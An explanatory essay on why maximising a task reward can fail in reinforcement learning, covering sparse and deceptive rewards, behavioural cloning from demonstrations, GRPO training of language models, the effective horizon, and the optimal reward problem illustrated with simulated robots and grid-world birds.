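# When maximising the task reward fails to produce the wanted behaviour, and how imitation signals change what is learned

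## What it means to train on a task reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, the reward. The system is not shown the right answers. It acts and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists board games, the steering of stratospheric balloons and robotics among the method's successes. Developers now also use it to train language models.

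To train a system on a task reward, someone writes the task down as a score and an algorithm maximises it. This often works, but it can fail, sometimes because the score is wrong and sometimes even though the score is right. A common response is to record a person or an animal doing the task well and train the system partly to imitate the recordings. The effect of these recordings is hard to see without knowing what training on a reward does by itself.

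### A robot and its reward

Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk at whatever speed an operator commands. Fifty times a second, the robot's computer reads the *state*, which consists of the joint angles, the tilt of the body, the current speed and the commanded speed. (Strictly, this is an *observation*, since the sensors miss things like the slipperiness of the floor, but the difference does not matter here.) The computer then sends a target angle to each motor, and those angles together are the *action*. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, which usually gives every possible action a probability in each state, and the computer draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers, which are called its *parameters* and written together as θ.

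The robot receives a reward after each action. The engineer might set this reward to 1 minus the gap between the actual and commanded speeds, in metres per second. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second would then receive 0.8 for a step if it moves at 0.8 metres per second, and 0 if it stands still. The reward measures how well the robot did at that step, but not how it could do better. A trial run of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, is called an *episode*.

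Maximising the reward of the next step alone would be a poor idea, since the robot might lunge forward to hit the right speed and then fall over. Algorithms therefore maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. As a rule of thumb, setting γ to 1 − 1/T makes the learner look about T steps ahead. For the walking robot, γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps, or two seconds. A fall five seconds away then has only 8% of the weight of a fall now, which may be less than the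 engineer intended.

### One update

Training needs a rule for changing θ. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the result behind it as the foundation of almost all later policy-optimisation algorithms. The robot runs one episode under its current policy while the computer records every state, action and reward. The algorithm then works out the return from each step onwards. Where that return is positive, it changes the parameters to make the action just taken more probable in that state. Where the return is negative, it makes the action less probable. In symbols:

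θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken, η is a small step size, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

In a simplified case, the robot chooses only between a long stride and a short one, and its policy has a single parameter, θ. The probability of a long stride is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 that is 50%, and the gradient of the log-probability of a long stride is 0.5. If the robot takes a long stride and receives a return of 2, with η = 0.1, θ increases by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of a long stride rises to 52.5%. A return of 4 would have moved θ twice as far. A return of −2 would have lowered the probability to 47.5%, and a return of zero would have left θ unchanged.

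The reward set the size and sign of the step, and the action the robot happened to take determined everything else about it. The short stride became less likely only because probabilities have to sum to one; the robot learned nothing about what a short stride would have earned.

This is true in general because of how the gradient is calculated. The aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of each possible episode's probability times its return. The identity ∇p = p ∇ log p turns the gradient of that sum into an average, over episodes the policy produces, of the return times the gradient of the episode's log probability. That log probability is the sum of a term from the policy and a term from the physics of the world. The physics term does not depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is why the same method works with a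 black-box simulator, a physical robot or a learned model of human preferences. The algorithm uses the reward's value for what the robot did and needs no information about where the reward came from.

The sum includes only rewards that the robot collected. If a brisk trot would earn the maximum reward, but the current policy would produce one only once in a billion episodes, then a thousand episodes will almost certainly contain no information about trotting. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the REINFORCE estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct in expectation, but that any one finite batch can differ from the true gradient.

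With the speed reward above, almost every return is positive, so plain REINFORCE makes almost every action the robot took more likely, including clumsy ones, and separates better actions from worse ones only over many episodes. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline*, typically the average return expected from that state, and weight each action by how far the return was above or below it. If every attempt goes equally badly, the weights are near zero and the policy barely changes.

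Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a second network that estimates returns. Some of them, which Murphy describes as deterministic policy gradients, move the policy towards actions for which the critic estimates a high return, even actions the robot has never tried. In these algorithms, reward does more than weight past actions. But the critic is trained on rewards for actions that were actually taken, so its estimates for all other actions are extrapolations.

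### Copying a demonstrator

An engineer who already has an example of good walking can use it directly. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person, an animal or another controller doing the task. *Behavioural cloning* treats such recordings as ordinary supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct answers. Dean Pomerleau used it to steer a vehicle in the late 1980s. The usual version makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible:

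θ ← θ + η Σₜ ∇ log π(a*ₜ | s*ₜ)

The stars mark the demonstrator's states and actions. Unlike in REINFORCE, the actions come from the demonstrator instead of the robot's own attempts, and each has a weight of one. The robot therefore needs no reward and can learn a trot that it would never have found by chance. However, the formula does not measure success at the task, so the demonstrator's bad habits count as much as the good ones. The method also requires a record of the demonstrator's actions, so a film of a dog is not enough, because it contains no motor commands.

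A subtler problem is that the training data cover only the states the demonstrator visited. Suppose the cloned policy makes a small error and the robot leans slightly further than the demonstrator ever did. No recording shows what to do from there, so the policy's next action is less reliable, and the lean grows. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot hand whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to observations outside the demonstrations. A policy can therefore copy the recordings accurately and still fail when it runs by itself.

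Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, built on the result. Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step adds a penalty of at most 1. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case it spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The extra penalty can therefore reach T × ε × T, or T²ε.

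With T = 1,000 and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the walking robot would take one wrong action every ten episodes on average if mistakes did no lasting harm. The bound allows an extra cost of 100 per episode, a thousand times as much. On some problems the cost does grow with the square of the episode length, so this growth is not just a result of a loose proof.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The engineer runs the cloned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data, trains again and repeats. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the extra loss then grows only in proportion to T. DAgger needs an expert who is available during training, so recorded demonstrations alone are not enough.

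Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the worst case, quadratic growth, is not inherent in cloning. The clone's shortfall in reward grows only linearly with episode length if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss given above. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. Foster and colleagues also cloned experts on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. After they rescaled rewards for length, the clones' shortfall did not grow as episodes got longer.

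By contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as motor angles, the error can grow exponentially with episode length, and that longer demonstrations do not help. This is again a worst case, and the simulated walker's clones did fine even though its actions were continuous too. Coverage probably matters most, meaning whether the demonstrations include the kinds of states that the policy will reach. *Physical AI* takes roughly this view, and adds that learning from human demonstrations has also solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed.

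### Objective, task reward, training reward, behaviour

We need separate names for four things that are easily lumped together as "the reward", from what the engineer wants to what the robot does.

The *designer's objective* is everything the engineer wants of the finished robot. It should walk at the commanded speed, avoid wearing out its motors, keep off the furniture and cope with a wet floor next month, but nobody writes most of this down. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite an earlier remark on how hard it is to assign a numerical value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

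The *task reward* measures success, here as 1 minus the speed gap. The *training reward* is the number used to compute Gₜ in the update. It may be the task reward alone, or it may include other terms, such as a bonus for staying upright or, as in one experiment with a robot dog, a score learned from demonstrations. The training reward affects the resulting *behaviour* only through updates on the episodes the robot happened to produce, so two training runs with the same training reward can end in different gaits.

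Abel and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to do something, and argue that she must decide separately what the task is and which signal will convey it to Bob. They suggest treating reward as an answer only to the question about the signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction with an analogy from evolution. A *fitness function* scores the learner's whole life, but the learner sees only a reward function. The designer searches for the reward function that produces the fittest learner, and this need not be the same as the fitness function.

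It is natural to assume that the objective, the task reward and the training reward should all be the same. A decent argument for this is that if the score captures everything the engineer wants, then a policy with the highest possible return is exactly what the engineer wants, and any extra term can only pull the policy away from it. The *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, also supports the assumption. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

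Abel and colleagues found exceptions to the hypothesis, at least for rewards that depend only on the present step, not on earlier history. One of their examples has two states with two actions in each. Alice will accept a policy that takes the second action in one of the states, or in neither, but not in both. No such reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the remaining one worse, because if taking the second action in either state alone doesn't lower a policy's value, taking it in both doesn't either. Alice can solve this problem by letting the acceptable policies differ slightly in value, but for some other tasks no reward of this type works even then.

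These are small constructed cases, and a walking speed is easy enough to express. The everyday difficulties are more practical. Roy observes that a badly specified reward causes unwanted behaviour and makes learning inefficient, and that most researchers never face the problem because they work on benchmarks that come with a reward. Some writers on AI alignment reject the assumption and hold that a reward is a tool for training and need not state the goal.

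For the walking robot, the assumption can fail in several ways. The robot may never produce the behaviour that earns the reward, so the update has nothing to strengthen. It may find the reward but have too little memory, foresight or training time to use it well, so that training on a different reward would give better results on the original task. Different behaviours may earn the same reward, as when shuffling on the knees and trotting cleanly both match the commanded speed. Or the reward may be wrong, so that the highest return goes to a behaviour the engineer would have ruled out had they thought of it.

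## When the learner never reaches the rewarded behaviour

A reward can describe success perfectly and still be useless for training, because a learner that almost never succeeds has almost no rewards to learn from.

### A lock with 20 steps

Suppose a lock opens only after 20 right actions in a row. At each step the learner chooses between two actions, one of which is right, and it gets no sign of progress before the end. The task reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to object to, since the policy that maximises it opens the lock every time.

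An untrained policy takes each action with probability one half, so it opens the lock with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. In all other episodes every return is zero, so REINFORCE multiplies every gradient by zero and the policy does not change, whether the attempt had 19 right actions or went wrong at the first. After half a million episodes, there is still a 62% chance that the policy has not changed.

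The first success helps only a little. If the policy has a separate parameter for each step, with a step size of 0.1 and no discounting, one success raises the probability of each right action from 50% to about 51.2%. The lock then opens once in 640,000 episodes instead of once in 1,048,576. Later successes come faster and learning eventually accelerates, but adding ten steps to the lock would multiply the wait for the first success by 1,024.

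No learning algorithm can find the rewarded behaviour quickly in every task. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any algorithm there is some task with T steps and A actions per step that needs about T × Aᵀ/2 steps of experience for an even chance of solving it. With 20 steps and two actions per step, that is about ten million steps of experience. When only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the learner may have to try almost every possible sequence.

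Engineers often choose rewards of this kind on purpose. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, note that in robotics a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else ensures that maximising the reward means completing the task. But the rewards that are easiest to get right tend to be ones the learner seldom receives, so it learns slowly or not at all.

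### Language models that fail every attempt

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming with the same kind of reward, a mark of right or wrong from an automatic checker. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers one problem several times, the checker gives each answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, is the answer's weight in the update. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

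If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so the model learns nothing from about 98% of the groups. For the remaining groups, Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if k of G answers are right, the update is √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. That factor is 0.24 for one right answer in 16 and 0.5 for eight. The only problem is therefore how rarely a right answer appears, since a group with just one still gets nearly half the weight of an evenly split group.

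Bay and Yearick also applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of problems would give no signal. The share falls to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. These figures include problems that the model always gets right, which need no more training. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems. More problems go unsolved in harder collections. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set within 16 samples.

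Measurements from actual training runs are similar. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with groups of four. Of the 800 groups logged in one run, 54.75% were all wrong and 14.5% were all right. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that when a model learned to act in simulated households, an average of 42% of groups had identical rewards, and the share varied between 10% and 90% during training. All-wrong groups were more common early on, when the learner most needs a signal.

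GRPO can still update the model when the advantage is zero, because many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems where its 512 attempts at each had been either all wrong or all right. The updates came mostly from the penalty, which doesn't depend on whether the model solves the problems.

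A run that cannot learn looks much like one that is slow to start. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. Verma later nearly stopped a run in which a larger model, training on competition mathematics, got zero reward on 70% of its steps. Verma had already written the order to stop it before finding that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

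As a simple remedy, Nie and colleagues gave every right answer a weight of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. All-wrong groups then push probability away from the failed answers, and some of it goes to right ones. After 200 training steps with groups of four, accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the group-relative version and 25.5% before training. However, the average push from all-wrong groups is proportional to the gradient of the success probability, and this gradient shrinks as success becomes rarer. On the lock, failed attempts would push the policy in almost random directions, with an average pull towards the right combination on the order of one in a million. The remedy therefore suits a model that already succeeds occasionally. Nie and colleagues' results fit this, as the share of problems solved in one try rose by 11.9 percentage points,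 but the share solved within 100 tries rose by only 2.2.

### Rewards that lead into a dead end

In the cases above, the reward gives the learner no direction, but it can also steer the learner the wrong way. Suppose the lock now gives a reward of 0.1 whenever the first action is wrong. Opening the lock still gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is unchanged. But an untrained policy receives about 0.000002 on average after a right first action and 0.1 after a wrong one, roughly 50,000 times as much. The update therefore makes the wrong action more likely, and the lock opens even less often than before.

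A reward like this is *deceptive*, meaning that steps that increase it lead away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can free them, and the obvious move of pulling them apart doesn't work.

Lehman and Stanley tested deception with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that indicated the direction of the goal. Small neural networks steered it. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT improved these networks by repeatedly copying the highest scorers in a population and altering the copies at random. Like gradient-based reinforcement learning, NEAT raises a score incrementally, but it doesn't use gradients. In one set of runs, the robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. The mazes had dead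 ends that ran close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well and had to accept a lower score before it could reach a higher one.

In a second set of runs, the score depended on *novelty* and not on the goal. Novelty was the average distance between a robot's finishing point and the nearest finishing points in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots. In a third set, parents were chosen at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

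| Scoring rule | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average to solve the medium maze, while scoring robots by their closeness to the goal took 56,334. On the hard maze, goal-based scoring was no better than picking robots at random.

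The experimenters added closeness to the goal as a guide. The task reward alone would be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so until a robot reached it, all the robots would score the same and selection would be random. Random selection succeeded in four of 40 runs on the hard maze, which is roughly what the task reward alone would have achieved, and selecting for closeness to the goal did no better.

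Rewarding novelty instead of progress towards a goal can also fail. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-based score in 2, which is not a significant difference. The definition of novelty matters as well. When they counted two robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the ordinary hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search succeeded partly because the experimenters chose to measure finishing points, which are what matter in a maze.

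### Why direct optimisation often works anyway

Reinforcement learning can succeed much faster than in the lock example. In the Atari game Freeway, the agent chooses among three actions at each of the first 50 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience for learning this part of the game, but two standard algorithms, PPO (which improves a policy directly) and DQN (which learns to estimate returns), each solved it in under 1.5 million.

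Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gap by considering a player that takes one action and then acts at random until the episode ends. In many games, the action that earns this player the highest average return is also the best action for an expert. In these games, a learner that starts out random can find good actions from its own attempts, without ever having to play a perfect game by chance.

They turned this into a measure of difficulty by way of a simple algorithm. At each step of the game, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with m episodes of random play, averages the returns, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. Then it moves on to the next step. Solving a game this way takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience, which equals T² × Aᴴ if

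H = k + log_A m

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H at which the learner has at least a one-half probability of finding the best policy. It is roughly the number of steps the learner must search exhaustively, plus the amount of random play, converted into steps.

Looking one step ahead is enough in principle for the lock, since a right first action leads to success more often than a wrong one. But the success rates are only 2⁻¹⁹ and zero, so m has to be of the order of 2¹⁹, and the effective horizon H comes to about 20, the whole length of the task. If the lock instead pays 1 for each right action up to the first mistake, the average return is about 2 after a right first action and 0 after a wrong one. A few episodes are enough to detect that difference, so H is small however long the lock is. This remains true if all the payments come at the end. Delay by itself therefore does little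 harm here, and the original lock is hard because nearly all attempts earn the same reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 deterministic environments, taken from Atari games, Procgen video games and small grid worlds. They listed every state in each environment, in some cases tens of millions, to calculate its effective horizon. In 104 environments, the action that looked best under random play was in fact the best, and PPO found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of these (77%). It did so in 15 of the other 51 (29%).

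The effective horizon also predicted how long learning took. The rank correlation between predicted and actual learning time was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, against 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case formula. For comparison, the two algorithms' learning times correlated with each other at 0.77. For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 31, while the worst-case formula's were typically off by a factor of 72 billion. The effective horizon was worse at predicting how changes to the reward affect learning time. When the researchers added potential-based shaping, a kind of extra reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, to the grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

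I think the main result is fairly strong evidence, although it covers only environments with no randomness and a limited set of actions. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete map of the environment, so an engineer cannot use it to decide in advance whether a new robot task is feasible. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one.

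The definition allows a starting policy other than random play, which probably explains much of why a right-or-wrong reward is enough to train language models. A program that typed at random would never solve a mathematics problem, so it would never receive the reward, whereas a pretrained model might solve the problem one time in five.

### Keeping the goal and improving the search

A natural reply is that the lock's reward is correct, so we should keep it and search better, using more computation, easier practice tasks or a bonus for exploring.

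More computation works when success is uncommon but not extremely rare. When Nie and colleagues raised the group size from four to eight, the accuracy of ordinary group-relative training rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that gives hard problems extra attempts, sampling answers until one is right or it reaches a cap. But the average number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate, which is 1,000 for a success rate of 0.001, a million for the lock, and a trillion for a lock with 40 steps.

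The evidence for easier practice tasks, or a *curriculum*, is better than I would have guessed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a map of ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the centre to a named tip. The model never succeeded, and ordinary training did not help. Three more elaborate methods also failed. One of them scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of success, which it estimates by letting the model finish the answer several times. If every attempt fails, the estimated chance is zero before and after each step, so the reward for each step is also zero. Letting a more capable model finish the answers did produce step-by-step rewards, but the learner's text degenerated into repeated characters.

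Prakash and Buvanesh then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points. The model learned the hard task with the same reward and algorithm. The choice of easy problems mattered. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. With five branches of two points, it looked up the answer in the list of connections. Mixing all the difficulties together worked, so the experimenters did not have to know in advance which difficulty would work. These results come from one puzzle and one small model, but in Verma's stalled run, the model also began to learn after a switch to an easier starting task.

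Tsao and colleagues train a network to tell successful robot episodes from failed ones, then add a reward at each step for being in situations typical of success. This roughly doubled the speed of learning for one large pretrained robot policy. They also prove that, in deterministic environments, a policy that maximises the combined reward maximises the original one too. However, the method needs some successes to learn from, and on the lock it would have none.

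Exploration bonuses can work without a single success, because they reward the learner for trying unfamiliar things. For one such algorithm, R-MAX, Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound on the number of steps needed, equal to the number of states times the number of actions times the episode length. Suppose the lock visibly jams after a wrong action. It then has 21 states, one for each of the 20 steps and one for being jammed, so the bound is 21 × 2 × 20 = 840 steps, or 42 episodes instead of a million. If the lock shows nothing until the end, the learner can distinguish situations only by the actions it has taken. There are about a million such situations, so the bonus doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. These bonuses normally shrink as the learner becomes familiar with its environment, though a learner with little memory may do better with a permanent bonus for actions it hasn't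 tried recently.

So the reply is right that the goal can stay as it is. But apart from brute computation, every remedy that worked added something the reward did not contain: easier problems, a visible jam, a decision to measure where a robot finishes. Demonstrations do the same, and on the lock they do it with very little data, since a single recording of someone opening it contains all 20 right actions.

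## When a limited agent does better with a different reward

A limited learner may do better at a task by training on a different reward, even if it does find the task reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg formalised this idea as the *optimal reward problem*.

### Two searches, one inside the other

The designer starts with a fitness function F, for example the number of worms an agent eats in its lifetime. The designer also has a set R of candidate training rewards. To test a candidate r, the designer builds it into an agent A, puts the agent into an environment M drawn from a distribution P, and lets it learn and act until the end of its life. This produces a history h, which scores F(h). The best candidate is the one with the highest average score:

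r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

The agent searches within each lifetime for behaviour that earns a high return under r, while the designer searches across lifetimes for the r that leads to high fitness.

The best r need not be the task reward, which gives 1 for each worm, because r affects the score only through the agent's behaviour. If the task reward is among the candidates, the best r scores at least as high as the task reward does. It scores higher if the agent falls short of the best behaviour when trained on the task reward and another candidate brings it closer.

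Singh and colleagues built an extreme case in which an agent lives for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes. The boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps, and after that every closed box contains food. The agent can't get any food in the first half of its life, so the task reward gives it no reason to touch the boxes during that time. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards penalised hunger less while a box was opening (0.01 per step instead of 0.05). With this reward, the agent spent the first half of its life learning to find and open boxes, so it already knew how when the food appeared.

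The best reward also depends on how long the agent has to learn. In Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), an agent scored 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but it had to carry a worm across the grid before it could catch a fish. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best training reward produced an agent that ate almost only worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best training reward produced an agent that fished. Although the scores stayed the same, a short-lived agent did better with a training reward that steered it towards what it had time to learn.

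### A worm the agent cannot see

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied agents with more permanent limits. In their main example, a simulated bird moves around a grid of nine squares, divided by walls into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two and stays there until eaten. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square.

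The bird learns a model of its world by counting how often each observation followed each action, then plans as far ahead as it needs to. It is limited by memory, because its model represents the situation using only the current observation and leaves out which corridors the bird has checked since its last meal.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
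| Moving at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Able to remember where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the task reward, the bird ate about 1/700 as much as one that moved at random. Suppose it finds its first worm in the top corridor. From its counts, it now estimates some probability of finding a worm there and zero probability in the other corridors, where it has never found one. But the new worm is always in one of the other corridors. Each time the bird returns to the top corridor and finds nothing, its estimate for that corridor falls but never reaches zero, so it keeps going back. The random bird doesn't get stuck this way because it doesn't plan. Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment with lifetimes of 10,000 steps and found that the bird with the task reward ate 1.09 worms on average, which fits a bird that eats once and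 then gets stuck.

The alternative rewards had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently. The best combination was

r = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing from the second part. Repeating it after 50 steps earns 0.97, several times the payment for a worm. The bird therefore sweeps through the corridors one after another, and because eating still pays something, it eats the worm when it gets there. Its model is as wrong as before and still predicts food in the wrong places, but the second part of the reward is large enough to outweigh the error.

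Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping could not have done this. It leaves the best policies unchanged, and the stuck bird is already following the best policy according to its own model. The reward has to change what the bird aims for, and the change has to be permanent because the worm keeps moving.

Much of the credit belongs to the experimenters, who had worked out that the bird needed a reason to keep exploring and supplied the measure of recency. That left the automatic search only two numbers to choose. The experimenters also tuned and tested the reward in the same tiny world.

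Two further experiments make it less likely that the result is a quirk of that world. In one, the bird could not distinguish two squares in a dark room, and with the task reward it kept walking in and out of the room on the same side. In the other, a fan blew the bird back whenever it took the direct route. In both cases, the best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong, so the bird took the long way round. The reward tuned for the dark room also worked in the windy world, where the bird earned 0.0782 per step with it, compared with 0.0806 with the reward tuned there and 0.0335 with the task reward. Rounded weights worked in both worlds, so the exact weights did not matter much.

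### Would an unlimited agent gain anything?

Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that could see the worm and whose only limit was how many steps ahead it could plan, and they varied that number. From the worst starting point, the bird had to plan eight steps ahead before any plan included a worm. A bird that plans three steps ahead and is six steps from the worm values every plan at zero, so it moves at random.

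The experimenters searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero the bird did not plan, so no reward could help it. At intermediate depths, the best reward greatly increased the number of worms eaten, sometimes by as much as two extra steps of planning would. At depth eight the gain vanished, because the task reward already produced the best possible behaviour.

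Sorg and colleagues conjectured that this holds in general and that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. Sorg's thesis states it as a fact. It is nearly true by definition, because they define the unlimited agent as the best of all possible rules for turning histories into actions, and no change of reward can improve on the best rule. It is harder to say which real learners come close enough to that agent for the conjecture to apply.

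It does suggest that on any fixed task, a learner that improves enough will not need a special reward. But whether a learner is limited depends on the task. Planning eight steps ahead is as good as planning without limit in a grid of nine squares, but it is very little in a large building. A learner that has to open a 20-step lock by chance is also limited, however large its network. Developers also tend to move on to harder tasks as learners improve.

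The gain from a different reward may not shrink steadily as the agent improves. It was zero for the bird that could not plan, rose as planning depth increased, and fell back to zero at a planning depth of eight, so improving a very weak learner can make the choice of reward matter more. Removing one limit while leaving another can also make an agent do worse with the task reward. When the worm was hidden, birds that planned ahead using the task reward ate less than birds that did not plan, because planning made them act on their faulty model.

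A designer could also improve the agent instead of the reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) compared using computing time for deeper planning with using it to improve the reward, in a slightly larger grid. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, agents did better by planning less deeply and using the time saved to improve the reward. With more time, they did better by planning deeply with the task reward. The result was different in the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on a full-size board. Learning a reward nearly doubled the computing time per move for a given amount of planning, but agents that did so still played better than agents with the same total time and only the task reward. No agent in the experiment came close to planning out the whole game, so they all had a planning limit that a learned reward could help make up for.

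The conjecture also assumes that the fitness function is right. Sorg states this assumption explicitly, but notes that designers often don't fully understand their own preferences. For example, a self-driving car may use the hard shoulder because nobody told it not to. An unlimited agent would maximise the fitness function, including any mistakes in it.

### Learning the reward during training

The searches described so far ran whole lifetimes for each candidate reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that improves the reward while the agent is running. Planning turns the weights in the reward into a value for each action, and the agent chooses high-valued actions more often. The weights therefore determine the policy, just as the parameters of a network do in REINFORCE. The algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would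 change the probability of the action just taken, which means following the calculation back through the planning. It keeps a fading sum z of these gradients and updates the weights θ by

θ ← θ + α × (task reward) × z

where α is a small step size. The agent plans with the learned reward, and the task reward only adjusts the weights. If the agent doesn't plan at all, the method reduces to an ordinary policy gradient.

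In the worm world with a visible worm, birds that planned far enough ahead gained nothing from an adjustable reward, as the conjecture predicts, while birds that planned less far ahead improved within a few thousand steps. Sorg and colleagues also gave some birds a false map without the inner walls, and a separate adjustable reward for every action in every situation. The bird that ignored the map learned fastest, and all of these birds eventually reached the best possible performance, though they took more than ten times as long as birds with a correct map.

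Sorg and colleagues prove that a reward table of this kind can make up for any error in the model. But a table that detailed can encode any policy, so filling it in amounts to learning the policy indirectly. A learned reward saves work when it is simpler than the behaviour it produces. With the correct map and a reward built from a few measures of recency, birds with a moderate planning depth reached the best performance sooner than with the full table. Birds with a very short planning depth never reached it, because the simple reward could not express everything they needed.

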